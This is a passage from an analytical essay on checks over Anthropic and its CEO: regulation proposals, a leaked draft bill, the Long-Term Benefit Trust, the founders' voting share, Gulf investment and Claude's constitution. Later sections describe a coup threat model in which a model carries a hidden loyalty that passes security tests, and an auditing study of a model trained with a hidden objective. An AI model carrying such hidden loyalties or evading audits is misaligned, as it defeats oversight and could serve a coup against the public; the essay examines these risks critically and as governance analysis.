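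Amodei was asking for a power to reverse releases just after the government had reversed one. His proposal differs from the government's action in what a company can know beforehand and what it can do afterward. Under his proposal, the law would name the four dangers, an outsider would assess the model against them, and safeguards would guard against political favoritism. The same rules would apply to OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, a power Congress had created for other purposes. The legal research group LawAI objected that such authorities were legally questionable and not designed with frontier AI in mind, and that the affected company got no due process. It wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

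The one real advantage of discretion is that officials can act quickly against a new danger, even if it isn't on a list. But officials who can act without giving reasons can also use that power to punish, and a company that knows this will be careful what it says. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon when the order came. Foreign customers also had to guess what Washington would do next. The British government began to study what losing access to American models would cost its economy, according to a *Financial Times* report that Kahn cites.

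Fixed rules can fail in the opposite way, by setting conditions so strict that nobody can use them. In October *Politico* obtained a draft bill Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model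 on sale. The bill would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, which Anthropic had helped to pass.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but the bar for using that power can't be so high that nobody uses it. He promised to revise the language on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue in court later. He notes that it can already do this, as it did with Fable 5, but only in a "terrible ad hoc fashion."

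Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, and Amodei's own analogy supports it. In March 2019, after two crashes, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, without asking a judge. A law could let the Commerce Department suspend a model at once, require it to publish its reasons within days, and give the company a quick hearing. That would keep most of the speed and remove most of the opportunity for revenge. The 737 MAX also shows why it matters who does the testing, because the FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. Anthropic's draft let AI companies pay their own evaluators, which gives evaluators who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient, even though the payment could not depend on the results. Hashim says the evaluators could also certify themselves.

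### Who gains from regulation?

The oldest complaint about Amodei's proposals is that they would help Anthropic. After the *60 Minutes* interview, Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* argued that rich companies can afford to comply with rules that keep newcomers out. Earlier that year, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had gone further and accused Amodei of wanting to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" in a podcast interview that Fortune (2025) covered. Huang has a commercial interest in opposing Amodei, who wants to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China.

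In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic's communications chief called that "complete and utter nonsense." David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence either way. Sacks made a more serious argument when he wrote that a "DMV for AI" would make models wait in line for approval and cause the United States to fall behind China. In his summary, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralize.

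Amodei answered that whether regulation protects incumbents depends on the regulation. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Lawfare gives the usual threshold as $500 million in annual revenue, but adds that startups dispute whether it spares them. Kahn mostly agrees with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all of them have to follow food safety rules.

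The exemptions resolve *Reason*'s complaint for small startups, but not for companies that have just outgrown them. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company taking in $500 million, but less than 0.02% for Anthropic at its August pace. Open models raise another problem, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off when the government objects. Regulators would therefore have to be stricter with open models before release, which would benefit companies like Anthropic that keep their models closed. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, but he has not said how a regulator would reverse the release of one.

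The leaked draft doesn't fit the capture theory well. If Anthropic wanted rules so strict that only it could follow them, it probably wouldn't have circulated a bill that Hashim considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic wanted protection from a government that had already punished it. Hashim agrees, though he also thinks the company put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. Anthropic was still shaping the law to suit itself, but by loosening the rules.

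Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, whatever Amodei's motives. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Amodei agreed in his November essay that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Stanton thought the Democrats might pass a law after taking control of Congress in January, though the White House would probably resist. On December 7 Amodei acknowledged mistakes over the leaked draft. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

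## What checks bind Anthropic and Amodei himself?

Congress has not passed the kind of law Amodei wants, so for now Anthropic has created most of the checks on itself. A group of outsiders elects most of its directors, and the company trains Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Anthropic gave part of the shareholders' power to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate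 Governance, 2023) explained that the number of these directors would rise in stages. It has been four of seven since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four current trustees; the fifth seat is empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems right, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model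 was dangerous.

Anthropic chose the original trustees, and trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. This selection process makes it hard for investors to pack the Trust, but it also means nobody outside Anthropic and the Trust has a say in who belongs to it.

The trustees cannot fire Amodei directly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the company's stock market filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to act through their four directors, who are a majority of a full board and could replace him as chief executive. Even then, he could keep his seat on the board, because the Trust doesn't fill it.

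But one director left in May, and the Trust had still not replaced him by late October. The Trust thus let its majority lapse for at least five months, with only three of the six remaining directors. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So on most questions Amodei could have defeated the Trust's directors with the votes of the other two.

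For one of the Trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can object to the Trust's choice of director, or to a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that a Nasdaq exemption allows her to do so. So the Trust can fill three seats freely and the founders control three more, while filling the deciding seat may require the employees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

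The employees might have decided the matter anyway. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, cites the episode when asking who could really say no at Anthropic. A formal vote at least gives employees a way to object without threatening to quit. It also increases the number of people who must consent, which is what Amodei wants for armies. But employees have leverage only while Anthropic needs them, and Claude already writes most of the company's code.

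Shareholders may be able to rewrite the Trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites statements by Anthropic and legal scholars that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The scholars called this a failsafe. In early October, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, made a similar complaint about secrecy two weeks later. The exact terms matter more now that the founders have a special share with just over half the general vote. If that share counts toward the required majority, they already have more than half the votes needed to change the body that is supposed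 to supervise them.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic created the founders' share for its stock market debut on November 19. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for the stock sale, this single share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. The founders thereby gained control of one seat that outside investors had previously filled.

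People who bought stock in the offering got very little control. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google, which own about 15% and 13% of the company, hold stock with no general vote. Suppliers have financial influence, however. Zinner puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $71 billion due within a year. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used such rights to pressure Anthropic, but a company with bills that large can't easily hold back its best model from the market for six months.

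Amodei needs at least three of the other six founders, one of whom is his sister, to agree on how to vote the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split the way the public's do. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has a majority of the votes at Meta by himself.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her Anthropic stock. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, so the pledge is worth about $16 billion per founder at the offering price of $83. The pledge may be a good answer to Amodei's worry about enormous fortunes, but it does nothing to reduce the founders' control. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of the stock and keep the same say over the special share. Rijo adds that Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

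Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. Any founder who wants to keep control can say something similar. A better argument is that Anthropic put a lot of business at risk when it refused Hegseth's terms in its dispute with the Pentagon, and a board that answered mainly to investors might well have given in.

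The listing did not change the directors' basic duty. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty legally protects them if they put safety ahead of profit, but it rarely forces them to, because it leaves most of the balancing to their own judgment.

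The listing did change who can sue over this duty. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can enforce it in court, and at a private company they need 2% of the shares. At a listed company $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 of Anthropic's shares at the offering price. A pension fund can now bring a case that only a very large investor could have brought in October. Someone harmed by a Claude model still can't bring such a case without buying stock first.

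### A model that refuses its maker

Amodei's warnings assume that the "country of geniuses" obeys whoever controls it. Anthropic is trying to make Claude refuse some orders, whoever gives them. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme military, economic or societal control. This is one of a handful of rules that no instruction can override. It follows Amodei's own reasoning that Claude's refusal should replace the refusals of the soldiers and clerks it displaces.

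Anthropic's rule requires Claude to refuse even if the request comes from the company itself. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable to courts or elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. The absolute rule applies only to flagrant cases, and Claude has to use its judgment about the rest.

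A soldier who refuses an order can go home and tell people about it. Claude can refuse, but Anthropic trains it not to resist being retrained or shut down. If the company engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes, Claude is supposed to stop helping and become passive, without lying, sabotaging the work or trying to escape. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a model with bad values might also think it was resisting a tyrant. But it means a leader who controls the training can use it to remove inconvenient refusals.

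Such a leader might not even have to retrain Claude. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-use models, but the company also has specialized models that don't fully fit it. Anyone at Anthropic planning to seize power would presumably choose a model that wouldn't refuse to help.

The rule is a much stronger check on people who can't alter the training, which means customers, governments and most of Anthropic's own staff. A general who rents Claude, for example, can't remove its objections. The rule constrains Anthropic's leaders mainly because an attempt to remove it could be exposed. They would need engineers to retrain the model, and any one of those engineers could compare the new instructions with the published text and call a reporter. That protection weakens as AI takes over the engineers' work, unless the AI doing the retraining objects too.

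### The promises he suggested

In his January essay, Amodei wrote that it might be valuable for AI companies to publicly promise not to do certain things, such as privately building or stockpiling military hardware, letting single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or using their products as propaganda to turn public opinion in their favor.

Anthropic has partly addressed propaganda. Its constitution tells Claude not to manipulate people and to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising them. This instruction applies to the model, not to the company's executives, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic does not appear to have made any public commitment on the other two issues, weapons and computing power. A pledge not to stockpile weapons would be easy to make today, so the omission is a little odd. A pledge about computing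 power would be more demanding, because someone would have to check what Amodei himself was running. The outside evaluators he promised to admit in September could do that, if their job includes reading the records of who used the machines and for what.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought take the danger from companies more seriously than Amodei does. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) they treat the leaders of AI projects as likely plotters, alongside heads of state and military officials. They also describe how the leader of a company's project could stage a coup without a state's infrastructure or an army of his own. He could build a model with a hidden loyalty to himself and sell it to the army, where it would pass every security test and then obey him on the day of the coup.

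The paper recommends that AI developers write rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most powerful systems with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. It also recommends that governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier. Claude's constitution contains such a rule, and Amodei's suggestion about computing power would partly address exclusive access. His list includes nothing on secret loyalties, although they are the danger a company is best placed to create.

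Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. An army that wanted to check Claude for hidden loyalties would therefore need much more access than a normal contract provides. The model's makers also wanted the auditors to have a fair chance, whereas someone who secretly gave a model such loyalties would hide the evidence better.

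### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors in 2024, citing national security. In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought there was easily $100 billion or more available in the Middle East, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

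He tried to separate money from control by seeking investors who would have only a financial stake. He still opposed building huge datacenters in the region because he feared giving authoritarian governments the technology itself. He also recognized that investors gain some soft power over a company that hopes they will invest in its next round. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. In February 2026 MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead a $30 billion round.

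A shareholder does differ from a datacenter host, since Gulf investors can't outvote the founders and owning stock doesn't let a government seize the models. But the memo is still bad evidence that self-restraint works as a check. Amodei gave up a rule he believed in because his competitors had not adopted it, and he expects that same pressure to push every AI company toward recklessness. He held out against the Pentagon, at considerable cost, over what Claude would do, but gave way over who could profit from it. He also has less of an excuse now, because by Zinner's account Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale alongside it, more than the sum he hoped to tap in the Gulf.

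### The dispute over "free will"

On November 25, Axios reported a debate about whether people should eventually let superintelligent systems make some decisions for them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described rivals objecting to a "utopia ruled by god in a box." Some people inside Anthropic reportedly thought sufficiently advanced AI could take on such a role. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control."

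Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes." He added that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him.

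His answer made his own view clear but didn't settle what his colleagues think, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Anthropic's position in its constitution is more guarded than the Axios headline implied. The company expects to give AI more independence as trust grows, but it calls for extreme caution before giving AI any high-stakes power that people couldn't take back, and wants to avoid making such decisions now.

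The dispute matters to the concentration of power because somebody has to train any AI that governs. If a country let Claude set its taxes, the people who write Claude's constitution would also influence those taxes, whatever their intentions. Even if voters approved this at the start, they would still need to be able to see how the model was trained and to take the power back.

### Should the public have a share of control?

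Some critics do not want to rely on the founders' good intentions. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), argue for AI that the government funds, owns and operates, so that the state does not depend on a few companies for a critical technology. Others want the public to have a say in how private models behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this by asking about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution and training an experimental model on the result. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about people with disabilities, to the instructions for its real models, but it never gave the public a vote on the rest.

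Full public ownership would shift the danger to the government. If the federal government had owned Claude, Anthropic could not have refused Hegseth's terms, and the president would have controlled both the country of geniuses and the army. Sitaraman and Pascal's version avoids the worst of this because the public system would exist alongside private ones. It would give the government an alternative to Anthropic, but the founders would still control Anthropic.

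A smaller reform would address the main weakness of the present structure, which is that the trustees choose one another. Anthropic could let outside bodies, such as a scientific academy or a group of allied governments, appoint two of the five trustees, starting with the seat that is now empty. The founders would keep their special share and investors would gain no power, but some of the people who choose Amodei's board would owe their positions to someone other than Anthropic and its trustees.
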